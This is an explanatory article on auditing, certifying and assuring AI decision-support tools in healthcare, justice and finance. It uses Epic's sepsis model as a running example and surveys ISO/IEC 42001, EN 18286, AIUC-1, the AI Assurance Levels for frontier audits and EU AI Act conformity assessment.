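# Auditing and certifying AI in healthcare, justice and finance, and the market for AI assurance

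## What it means to audit and certify an AI system

An audit of an AI system is a systematic examination of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, and it ends in a report. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that the system, or something connected with it, meets a standard. Accountants were auditing company books and engineers were certifying boilers long before AI existed. Hospitals, courts and banks now buy decision support, which is software that informs a decision a person formally makes. Auditing and certification matter here because few of these buyers can check the software themselves.

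### A hospital and a sepsis alert

Suppliers of electronic health records routinely offer hospitals AI tools, such as one that flags patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. About 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks or likely course, and 74% of those with predictive AI got models from the company that supplied their record system.

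Epic Systems, the market leader among those companies, released a sepsis model in 2018. Buyers of such a model usually see its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers who tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations in Michigan got 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Part of the problem was that Epic had trained the model on cases that doctors had already spotted, so a high score could reflect little more than the doctors' own suspicion.

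By then hundreds of hospitals were using the tool. In the Michigan test it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, explains that routine use had not revealed this because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge performance across a population. False alarms at least annoy staff, but a patient the tool misses triggers no alert and looks to them like any other patient who got worse.

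A more diligent hospital might log every score and compare it with the patient's outcome, but the alert itself affects that outcome. If a doctor responds with antibiotics and sepsis never develops, the log shows a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) describes how the more good a tool does, the more its measured accuracy understates its benefit. Withholding the output for randomly chosen patients would avoid this distortion, but it would deny those patients something that may by then be standard care.

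*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can also harm patients while its AUC holds steady or rises. In its example, a cancer centre wants to cut back on palliative radiotherapy, so it reserves the treatment for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them, although fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

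In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of these survive six months with or without treatment. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 25% without. While everyone gets radiotherapy, the AUC is 0.60. Once the centre follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, 15 more of every 100 of them die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.68.

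The same mathematics, in its simplest setting, gives the opposite result for a sepsis tool. If alerts bring a helpful treatment to high-risk patients who would otherwise have gone without it, the AUC falls. A hospital that sees the tool's AUC drop therefore cannot tell from that figure alone whether the tool is getting worse or saving lives.

Patients know the least about how well an AI system works, because they seldom see its scores and each has only one outcome to go on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a commercial American algorithm that used past spending on patients to measure how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, the algorithm under-identified them for extra care. Researchers found this by auditing data on 49,618 people, and no single patient could have detected it.

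### The basic terms

Assurance is the broadest term and covers any activity that gives others justified confidence in a claim about a system. Epic provides assurance when it publishes test results in enough detail for a hospital to check them. Assurance also includes a trial in which the hospital runs the tool with its alerts hidden from staff and counts the cases it would have caught.

An audit is narrower because it checks a system against set criteria. An auditor of the sepsis tool might have to establish whether it catches at least 60% of cases in this hospital, with no more than five false alerts for each true one. The auditor then reports the answer, along with any reservations. In certification, a third party uses such findings to formally state that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. A certificate lets a buyer decide faster but leaves out the auditor's reservations.

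ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for this field, defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that specified requirements are fulfilled. The procedure can end in failure. The requirements may come from a law or a voluntary standard, and depending on the rules, the company may assess itself or need an outside assessor.

In accreditation, an authoritative body confirms that an assessor (here, any auditor, certifier or evaluator) is competent and impartial. An accreditation body would accredit the firm that certifies the sepsis tool, not the tool itself. American health bodies such as URAC instead use "accreditation" for their approval of health-care organisations, which is closer to certification in ISO/IEC's terms.

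Outside standards work, people use these terms loosely. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, found that auditing, impact assessment, evaluation and assurance are often used interchangeably. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, use "certification" only for the competence of professionals, while ISO/IEC also apply it to products and organisations. A hospital told that a tool is "certified" or "independently audited" learns very little unless it also knows who examined what, and against which criteria.

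### First, second and third parties

The provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relationship to the provider and the deployer. Epic's tests of its own tool are first-party assessments, even if Epic hires an outside consultant to run them under its control. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the result, such as the hospital using the tool or a purchasing body acting for several hospitals. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the result.

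*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022. The study followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which were running the tool. Most of the researchers worked at those systems, so the study is closest to a second-party assessment, even though it is academic research.

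Definitions differ on whether an assessor paid by the company it examines can be a third party. Groves and colleagues call an assessor second-party if it has a contract with that company, and third-party only if it has none. A certification firm that Epic paid could therefore be a third party under ISO/IEC's definition and a second party under theirs. Neither label settles how far to trust the firm. Bogen's test is more useful because it covers who decides which systems the assessor may examine, which questions it may ask and what it may publish. Independence also has a drawback, since a company's own engineers usually have the best access to data and code. First-party testing can find faults that an outsider with only a week and a set of documents would miss.

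### The chain of trust

Hospitals, banks, courts, insurers and patients that act on a certificate are called relying parties, and most have never met the assessor. Their confidence depends on four steps, any of which can fail: a standard sets the requirements, an assessor checks the tool against them, an accreditation body vouches for the assessor, and the relying party reads the result.

Whoever writes the standard for an audit chooses how to define the condition and measure performance, and those choices determine a good part of the verdict. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital system and scored it against three established definitions of sepsis. A definition common in research yielded 5,832 cases and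 an AUC of 0.89, the one used for US hospital quality reporting yielded 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94, and the one used for public-health surveillance yielded 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85. The model ranked patients best under the quality-reporting definition, but its alerts were most often right under the research definition.

An audit's result also depends on whether it scores a tool once per patient or at every prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the same tool both ways on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. They got an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one when they used each patient's highest score. The AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one, when they used the hourly scores, as staff would see them, and checked whether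 sepsis followed within eight hours. An assessor could therefore truthfully certify the tool as excellent under one standard and poor under another. The gap varies, however, and Dutta and colleagues, whose hospitals had trained the tool on their own patients, still found an AUC of 0.84 over the same eight hours.

Assessors can lack skill, access or independence. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that assurance firms struggle to hire people who combine technical, legal and governance knowledge, and that clients withhold information, citing commercial secrecy. Fraud is also possible. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an anonymous whistleblower in March 2026 accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance paperwork, of fabricating evidence for information-security certificates and steering customers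 to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. The accusations are unproven and do not concern AI certificates, but someone relying on the finished certificates could not have detected such fabrication from them. Bogen recommends that assessors disclose their methods and the version they examined, and set the acceptable range of results before testing. These steps make careless or flattering assessments easier to detect, but not fabricated evidence.

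An accreditation body is meant to catch weak assessors by judging their competence for a stated scope, without repeating their work. The American body ANAB, for example, accredits forensic laboratories and product certifiers, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity Assessment Vocabulary Released*. Accreditation for chemical analysis does not show that a laboratory can test an algorithm. In September 2025, accreditation was missing for much AI work. The UK government found that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, was issuing any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance.

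The reader of a certificate may also apply a sound result to the wrong situation. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied would have needed to set the alarm at scores ranging from 14 to 37 out of 100. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital that borrowed its threshold from another could miss many patients or give its nurses more alerts than they can handle. The test excluded 30% of sepsis cases at the Michigan site because they began in the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the developer advises against using the scores that early. Wong and colleagues urge each hospital to validate the tool locally. They also note that they did not design their study to measure deaths, so it does not show that the tool saves lives.

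### Four things a certificate can cover

ISO/IEC allow almost anything to be the object of an assessment, from a design to a single claim. For AI, four objects matter most.

| Object | What the assessor checks in the sepsis case | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Whether one version of the tool reaches a stated accuracy on stated patients | Whether it works on this hospital's patients and with its alarm settings |
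| Management system | Whether the provider has procedures for testing, recording faults and releasing updates, and follows them | How accurate any particular tool is |
| Organisation that uses AI | Whether the hospital tests tools locally, assigns responsibility and reviews alerts | Whether the tool it bought is any good |
| Person | Whether an auditor has passed an examination or shown relevant experience | Whether that auditor had the time and access to do this job well |

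Sellers have a reason to let a certificate for one object pass as a certificate for another. A provider could follow every documented procedure for choosing what its sepsis model should predict and still choose the cases that doctors had already spotted. The provider would deserve a certificate for its management system, but the tool would miss most sepsis cases. Conversely, a hospital might buy an accurate product from a provider with chaotic procedures and get a worse one at the next update.

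A good product can also fail because of how its deployer uses it. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute on sepsis alerts, the same model's hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance, because early false alarms silenced later warnings closer to the onset of sepsis. A certificate for the product would not cover the hospital's decision to mute alerts, but a certificate for the hospital might, if its standard required someone to check the effect of muting.

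Certificates for individuals are the furthest removed from the patient. The UK government nevertheless favours building a profession of AI assurers first and certifying individuals later, because it considers the market too immature to gain much yet from accrediting firms or certifying their methods. This may improve the supply of competent auditors, but it does not give a hospital an assessment of the specific tool it is considering.

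### Healthcare, justice and finance

Sepsis alerts, bail scores and credit scores inform serious decisions whose consequences often can't be undone, such as a patient's death, a defendant's months in jail or the loss of a family's house. A clinician, judge or loan officer is formally responsible for the decision, but usually can't check the score any better than junior staff can.

The sectors differ in who is harmed and who can object. In a hospital, the patient bears the harm, and staff mostly want what the patient wants. But patients rarely learn that software played a part in their care, so they seldom know they have anything to complain about. Loan applicants know when a lender has refused them, but the lender sees only the mistakes that end in default, because applicants it wrongly refused never get the chance to repay.

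In criminal justice, an inaccurate risk score can lead a court to jail a defendant unnecessarily or to release one who then harms a stranger. Defendants have a hearing and often a lawyer, protections that most patients and borrowers can't count on. But a defendant held in jail cannot prove that they would have returned to court, and the stranger who might be harmed has no say in the hearing.

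## Stating a claim and choosing a standard

An audit needs a claim that test results could contradict, so a supplier that calls its sepsis tool "trustworthy" gives the auditor nothing to check. To write a testable claim, the hospital has to specify the tool's intended use, the patients it covers, the alternative it must beat, the measure of success, the pass mark, the period, and which changes to the tool would leave the result valid.

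### A claim that can fail

Suppose a hospital wants the tool to catch at least 80% of sepsis cases while alerting on no more than 10% of patients. The 80% is the tool's sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis whom it flags. The 10% protects the staff, since a tool that flagged everybody would have a sensitivity of 100%. Written out in full, the claim might read:

> Version 2.1 of the tool alerts ward staff to adult inpatients who may be developing sepsis, so that a clinician examines them sooner. On this hospital's general wards, from January to June 2027, it will catch at least 80% of the stays in which sepsis (by the usual research definition) begins more than an hour after admission, while flagging at most 10% of all stays. A case counts as caught only if the tool flags it before a clinician orders antibiotics for suspected sepsis. The tool will also catch more cases than the early-warning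 score nurses use now, when both flag the same number of stays. The result stands for twelve months, provided nobody changes the model, the alert threshold, the muting of repeat alerts or the data that feed the tool.

The intended use determines which errors are serious. A false alert that sends a nurse to look at a patient wastes a few minutes. If the tool started antibiotics by itself, the same alert could do harm, and 10% might be far too many. The condition about antibiotics prevents cases that doctors have already spotted from being counted as the tool's successes. Counting such cases was part of the problem with Epic's first model.

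The choice of patients, and of the definition of sepsis, changes what the two percentages mean on the ward. A nurse who gets an alert mostly wants to know how likely it is to be right, and that follows from a short formula:

share of flagged patients with sepsis = sensitivity × share of all patients with sepsis ÷ share of all patients flagged

Of the 198,494 encounters Dutta and colleagues studied in Massachusetts, 5,832 met the research definition of sepsis. A tool that only just met the claim would flag 19,849 encounters and catch 4,666 of those cases. About 24% of the flagged patients would have sepsis, so there would be roughly three false alarms for each true one. Only 2,366 encounters met the definition used for hospital quality reporting. A tool that only just met the claim on that definition would also flag 19,849 encounters but catch 1,893 cases, with more than nine false alarms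 for each true one. The tool would meet the claim under either definition, but nurses might well start ignoring its alerts under the second.

No tool could satisfy the claim on a ward where more than 12.5% of patients develop sepsis, because catching 80% of those cases would mean flagging more than 10% of the ward. In an intensive care unit where 15% of patients develop sepsis, for example, the tool would have to flag at least 12% of them.

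A claim needs a comparator, which is easy to forget. An AI system with a sensitivity of 80% is worse than the nurses' existing score if that score would reach 85% with the same number of alerts. The comparison has to use the same patients and the same number of alerts, because either method could raise its sensitivity just by flagging more patients.

The claim above limits flagged stays but not alerts, so a tool could interrupt staff twenty times about one patient and use up only one stay of its allowance. A hospital worried about interruptions should cap alerts per nurse per shift as well as flagged stays. It should also decide whether the measured sensitivity must reach 80% or whether the lower end of the margin of error must, which is much harder to achieve when there are few cases.

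The last sentence of the claim gives the result an expiry date and lists the changes that would void it sooner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. Every finding should state the conditions under which it is valid, and should lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding. One reason the paper gives is "configuration drift", in which a relaxed filter or a new threshold changes how the whole system behaves even though the underlying model stays the same. By that reasoning, a hospital that moves the alert threshold after the audit is running a tool that the audit did not test.

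### The assurance case

A pass mark alone doesn't tell a reader why to believe the result. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries write safety cases, which Brundage and colleagues describe as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that justify the safety of a system. An assurance case does the same for any claim. It splits the main claim into smaller ones, explains why the main claim depends on each, and attaches evidence that a sceptic could inspect. A short one for the sepsis tool could look like this:

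| Smaller claim | Why the main claim depends on it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The test counted the right cases | A tester who chose the definition after seeing the results could pick the most flattering one | A test plan dated before anyone opened the data; clinicians' review of a random sample of records |
| The tested patients resemble those the tool will serve | Leaving out difficult patients would raise the score | Every stay in the six months, with a count of exclusions and the reason for each |
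| The tool met both figures and beat the nurses' score | These are the numbers the hospital cares about | Counts of flagged and unflagged stays, with and without sepsis, by ward and patient group |
| The tool in use is the one tested | A new version or setting would make the counts irrelevant | A log of versions and settings |
| Somebody will notice if performance falls | The result has to last for months after the test | A named person, a schedule of checks, and a level at which that person switches the tool off |

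In a hypothetical trial, the hospital runs the tool for six months with its alerts hidden from staff, so that treatment doesn't distort the figures. There are 10,000 stays, and sepsis develops in 300 of them. The tool flags 940 stays, including 246 of the 300. That gives a sensitivity of 82% with alerts on 9.4% of stays, and the supplier says the tool has passed.

A reviewer then compares the time stamps and finds that 60 of the 246 flags came after a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Only the other 186 count as catches, so the sensitivity drops to 62% and the claim fails. The supplier's arithmetic was correct, but the fault was in the first row of the table, and a reviewer who had seen only the headline percentages would have missed it.

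Suppose instead that every time stamp is in order, but 40 of the 300 cases were in cancer patients and the tool caught only 20 of these. It caught 226 of the other 260, or 87%. The claim passes as written, although the tool missed half the sepsis cases in a group for whom infection is especially dangerous. To guard against this, a hospital would have had to write a minimum for each group into the claim before the test. Afterwards it can still keep the tool off the cancer wards, but it can't fairly tell the supplier that the tool failed.

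Suppliers will often draft the assurance case, since they know the product best, and they will tend to pick measures on which it does well. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to set their own metrics and criteria instead of just confirming the supplier's.

### Levels of assurance

Two assessors could both report that the tool meets its claim, one after reading the supplier's documents for a week and the other after running the tool for six months with its alerts hidden. In other industries, auditors signal this difference by giving either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the same purpose. A level describes how sure the auditor is, not how good the system is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

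| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What can still escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment; documents that don't match practice | $300,000–600,000 |
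| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the system's internals, samples of test logs, incident records, staff interviews | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large training runs that the company hasn't disclosed | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
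| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of yet | Several million dollars a year |

The extra access changes what an auditor can honestly write. At AAL-1 the auditor might report finding no evidence of a certain danger in three weeks of testing, which doesn't show how thorough the testing was. At AAL-2 the auditor can report having repeated the company's own tests and got the same results, and also checks that the model being audited is the one customers are using. At AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must fund the audit. Even so, the authors think a very suspicious reader wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

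When they published in January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to follow by mid-2026 and thought the two highest levels might be ready during 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, so they have some stake in deeper audits becoming normal.

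The levels were designed for leading AI developers and only partly fit a sepsis tool or a credit score. Much of the work at AAL-3 and AAL-4 goes into finding secret training runs and ruling out tampered hardware, which a hospital has little reason to pay for. Even the cheapest level would be expensive for one hospital to buy for one tool, although hospitals with the same supplier could split the cost.

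A hospital also finds out which patients developed sepsis, and an auditor of a general-purpose model usually lacks this kind of evidence. The hospital can compare six months of hidden alerts with these outcomes to get direct evidence about the 80% figure, without seeing the model's internals. Fairly shallow access can therefore support strong confidence if the claim is narrow and local. The comparison doesn't show how the supplier chose its training cases or whether it tests updates before releasing them. To assess those, an assessor would need the logs, incident records and interviews included in AAL-2.

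Some auditing habits carry over well to sector tools. An assessor can repeat a sample of the supplier's tests, confirm which version is running, and list the assumptions that remain untested. The warning about what Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness" also applies. An auditor who examines a company's best-performing system may judge it correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the company's other systems. The supplier of a sepsis tool could cause a similar error by sending the assessor to the hospital whose patient data it used to train the tool.

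### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

Many more suppliers will offer a certificate than a claim as specific as the one above. The most likely certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI, published in December 2023. According to CEPA, a think tank, the standard requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates.

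The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. In stage 1, the auditor reviews the documents and the design of the management system. In stage 2, the auditor checks whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a lighter surveillance audit each year.

A sepsis supplier with this certificate has shown an outsider that it has a process for spotting and handling risks, but the certificate doesn't show what share of sepsis cases its tool finds. CEPA similarly points out that OpenAI's certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate. AWS, Google and Microsoft have certificates for parts of their AI operations, so a hospital should also check that the certificate's scope includes the team behind its own tool.

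ISO writes standards but leaves inspection to private certification bodies, which must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes a newer standard that adds requirements for AI. That standard came out in July 2025, about nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001, so a certificate issued before then predates the AI-specific rules for certifiers. BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* explains that, because the market is so new, ISO/IEC 42006 sets out how much expertise a certifier's staff need in each role. Better-qualified auditors should find more of the weaknesses in a supplier's procedures.

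The British accreditation body UKAS ran a pilot to decide which certifiers were competent. The first group had seven firms and the second had twelve more, and UKAS staff observed audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. UKAS gave its first accreditation to BSI, the British Standards Institution. BSI (2025) announced this on 17 November 2025, but CEPA dates it to January 2026, and BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) is dated 27 January. In the United States, Schellman, an audit firm, was the first body ANAB accredited for the same work.

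There seems to be no authoritative count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO's yearly survey covered sixteen standards in its 2024 edition, but not this one, according to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). For comparison, the survey counted 96,709 certificates for information security and almost 1.5 million for general quality management.

### EN 18286, AIUC-1 and the NIST framework

EN 18286:2026 resembles ISO/IEC 42001 but has a narrower purpose. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, published it in July 2026 for providers of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* ties it especially to Article 17 of the Act, which requires these providers to have a quality management system. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standard's citation took effect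 on 14 October 2026. Since then, following the standard has given providers a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

CEN-CENELEC's consultation draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), uses "quality" in an unusual sense, to mean compliance with all the requirements of the AI Act that apply to providers. It has clauses on identifying those requirements, managing data, verifying and validating the system, controlling changes, monitoring the system after sale and reporting serious incidents. An annex covers consulting affected people about their fundamental rights, which a buyer wouldn't expect in an ordinary quality manual. Medical device makers usually have a quality system already, and under the draft they can add the new requirements to it.

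An assessor who finds that a supplier conforms to EN 18286 has therefore confirmed that the supplier is organised to meet its legal duties in Europe. The standard applies to every sector, so it can't contain a pass mark for a sepsis tool, and it covers the provider, not whether the hospital uses the tool sensibly. Another annex to the draft matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that has met one standard has already done some of the work for the other. CEPA says the two aren't interchangeable and expects large companies to pay for both, while small ones may struggle to pay the consultants and auditors.

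AIUC-1 comes closer to testing a product. It covers AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as updating a record or sending a message. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. Fortune (2025) described the company, which had just raised $15 million, as aiming to build insurance, audits and certification for agents. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls across safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits, which suits software that changes every few weeks. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

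Zeltser also has several concerns about AIUC-1. The standard does not define "agent", so the supplier decides which product to submit, and with which tools and data. A supplier whose sepsis tool only displays a score might not qualify, or might submit a scheduling assistant instead and advertise that certificate on the same web page as the sepsis tool. The supplier also chooses its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this to credit-rating agencies taking fees from the companies they rated, which helped inflate ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

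AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses they had insured. That incentive is real, but it applies only where AIUC has sold a policy and the harm leads to a claim, and patients seldom find out that software contributed to their harm. BSI also has several roles, as Britain's national standards body and as a certifier. The difference is that UKAS, which doesn't belong to BSI, judges BSI's competence.

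In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, partnered with AIUC on an AI assurance certification. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an examination in which a licensed accountant assesses an organisation's controls over its information systems (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). The same month, the AICPA opened a consultation on changing the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

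The pairing makes sense because SOC 2 covers the supplier's general controls but not risks specific to agents, such as unauthorised actions. A hospital that received both reports would know more about the supplier's security and about how one agent behaved under test, but it still wouldn't know how many sepsis cases the product misses.

Buyers may also see AIUC-1 in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of suppliers' security credentials. The Alliance began accepting the certificate in June and already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Buyers can use a listing to confirm that a certificate exists, but not as an independent assessment of its worth, because the Alliance is also one of AIUC-1's technical contributors.

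Sales material often lists the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American government's standards agency, alongside these three. The framework is voluntary guidance with no official certificate. A supplier can say it follows the framework without an outside check, so a hospital should ask for the documents the supplier produced while applying it.

### Process standards and performance standards

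The main complaint about standards like ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 is that they certify paperwork. A stage 2 auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 is supposed to go beyond the paperwork and check that people do what it describes, but a company can follow its testing procedure faithfully and still get poor test results. Sensiba, an audit firm, says that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't measure whether an agent's safeguards work, or how badly the agent fails when they don't. That is accurate, though Sensiba has an interest in saying so because it offers AIUC-1 audits. The complaint also applies to parts of AIUC-1. Zeltser points out that some of its safety and society controls rest on judgement, and that documentation alone can satisfy them.

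Defenders of process standards reply that no fixed performance threshold fits every use, and the sepsis arithmetic supports them. A rule requiring 80% sensitivity with alerts on at most 10% of patients would be impossible to meet in some intensive care units, while on wards where sepsis is rare, a tool could meet it and still give staff a flood of false alarms. Even the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, which all ran the same tool, needed different alarm settings to catch the same share of cases. Lenders and courts would want entirely different measures.

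Fixed numbers also go out of date. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told CEPA that it is hard for rigid regimes to keep up with the technology, though a company that has to follow the rules has an interest in saying so. Suppliers can also tune their products to a published pass mark, so a tool's test score could improve without the tool working any better on the ward.

The reply is a sound objection to a universal pass mark, but a process certificate is still not evidence of accuracy. Both sides could accept a standard that leaves the pass mark open but requires somebody to choose it before the test. The supplier would state the tool's intended use and version, each hospital would set the figures for its own patients, and the report would include the counts whether or not the tool passed.

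A supplier that follows a good process standard should already have most of this on file. The draft of EN 18286 has clauses on validation, changes and monitoring after sale, and a company probably couldn't satisfy them without keeping test plans and results. A hospital shown a certificate can ask for those records. If the supplier can't produce a dated test plan and the raw counts, the certificate should give the hospital little reassurance.

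## Going through European conformity assessment

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to complete a conformity assessment before selling them or putting them into use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed these duties, so no provider has to comply yet. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the consolidated text of the amended Act.

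An outside assessor will usually check the sepsis tool, which is sold in Europe as a medical device. The providers of two other systems, a model a bank uses to score loan applicants and a tool that helps judges research the law and apply it to a case, assess their own work. All three systems have to meet the same technical requirements.

| | Sepsis tool | Credit-scoring model | Judges' tool |
|---|---|---|---|
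| Why it is high-risk | Device law requires a third party to assess it | The Act lists credit scoring of individuals | The Act lists help with interpreting facts and law |
| Duties begin | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Who assesses it | A notified body | The provider | The provider |
| Certificate | Up to five years | None | None |
| CE marking | With the notified body's number | Without a number | Without a number |
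| Entry in the Act's database | None | By the provider | By the provider and the court |
| User's rights impact assessment | Usually none | Required | Required |

### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

Under Article 6, AI in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law must require a third party to assess the product. Medical device law, one of these laws, lets makers of the simplest devices assess their own products. But a notified body, an assessor designated by a member state, must usually assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The sepsis tool would therefore normally be high-risk.

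The other two systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their uses. The credit entry covers models that score individuals, but not those that rate companies or only detect fraud. The justice entry covers tools that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case.

A provider may still conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that sorts incoming court files might qualify for this exception, which never applies to systems that profile people, such as credit-scoring models. Guidelines on these judgements were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission had produced only a draft by June, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

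A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing the registration requirement. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, records objections from consumer groups, doctors and data protection authorities. The final law keeps the requirement but drops the summary of the provider's grounds, so the public can see which exception a provider used but not why the provider thought it applied.

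### The requirements

Articles 9 to 15 apply to all three systems. The provider has to manage risks, use representative data and check them for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging, give users instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and security. The documentation has to give accuracy for the specific groups the provider intends the system for, such as cancer patients for the sepsis tool.

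Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test a system against metrics and thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The Act sets no thresholds of its own, so a provider can still choose one that is easy to meet.

A bank that follows the internal governance rules in financial services law automatically meets most of Article 17, which requires a quality management system. It still needs the Act's own arrangements for managing risk, monitoring the model in use and reporting serious incidents. A software company that sells credit models but isn't a regulated financial institution must meet Article 17 in full.

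### Assessment by the provider alone

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. For every use in Annex III except biometrics, it requires "internal control", which involves no notified body. Credit scoring, pricing of life and health insurance, law enforcement tools and tools for judges all take this route.

A bank that built its own credit model would make three checks under Annex VI. It would verify that its quality system meets Article 17, examine the technical documentation to judge whether the model meets the requirements, and confirm that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. Annex VI allows the people who built the model to do these checks, and doesn't require the bank to send the results to a regulator. A careful bank might still hire an outside auditor, but the audit would not lead to a certificate under the Act.

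The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces. Providers can choose self-assessment only if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, they need a notified body to assess the system. If the system is for police use and the provider doesn't self-assess, a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, carries out the assessment instead. A tool that estimates a suspect's risk of reoffending needs no outside assessment, even if the police use it.

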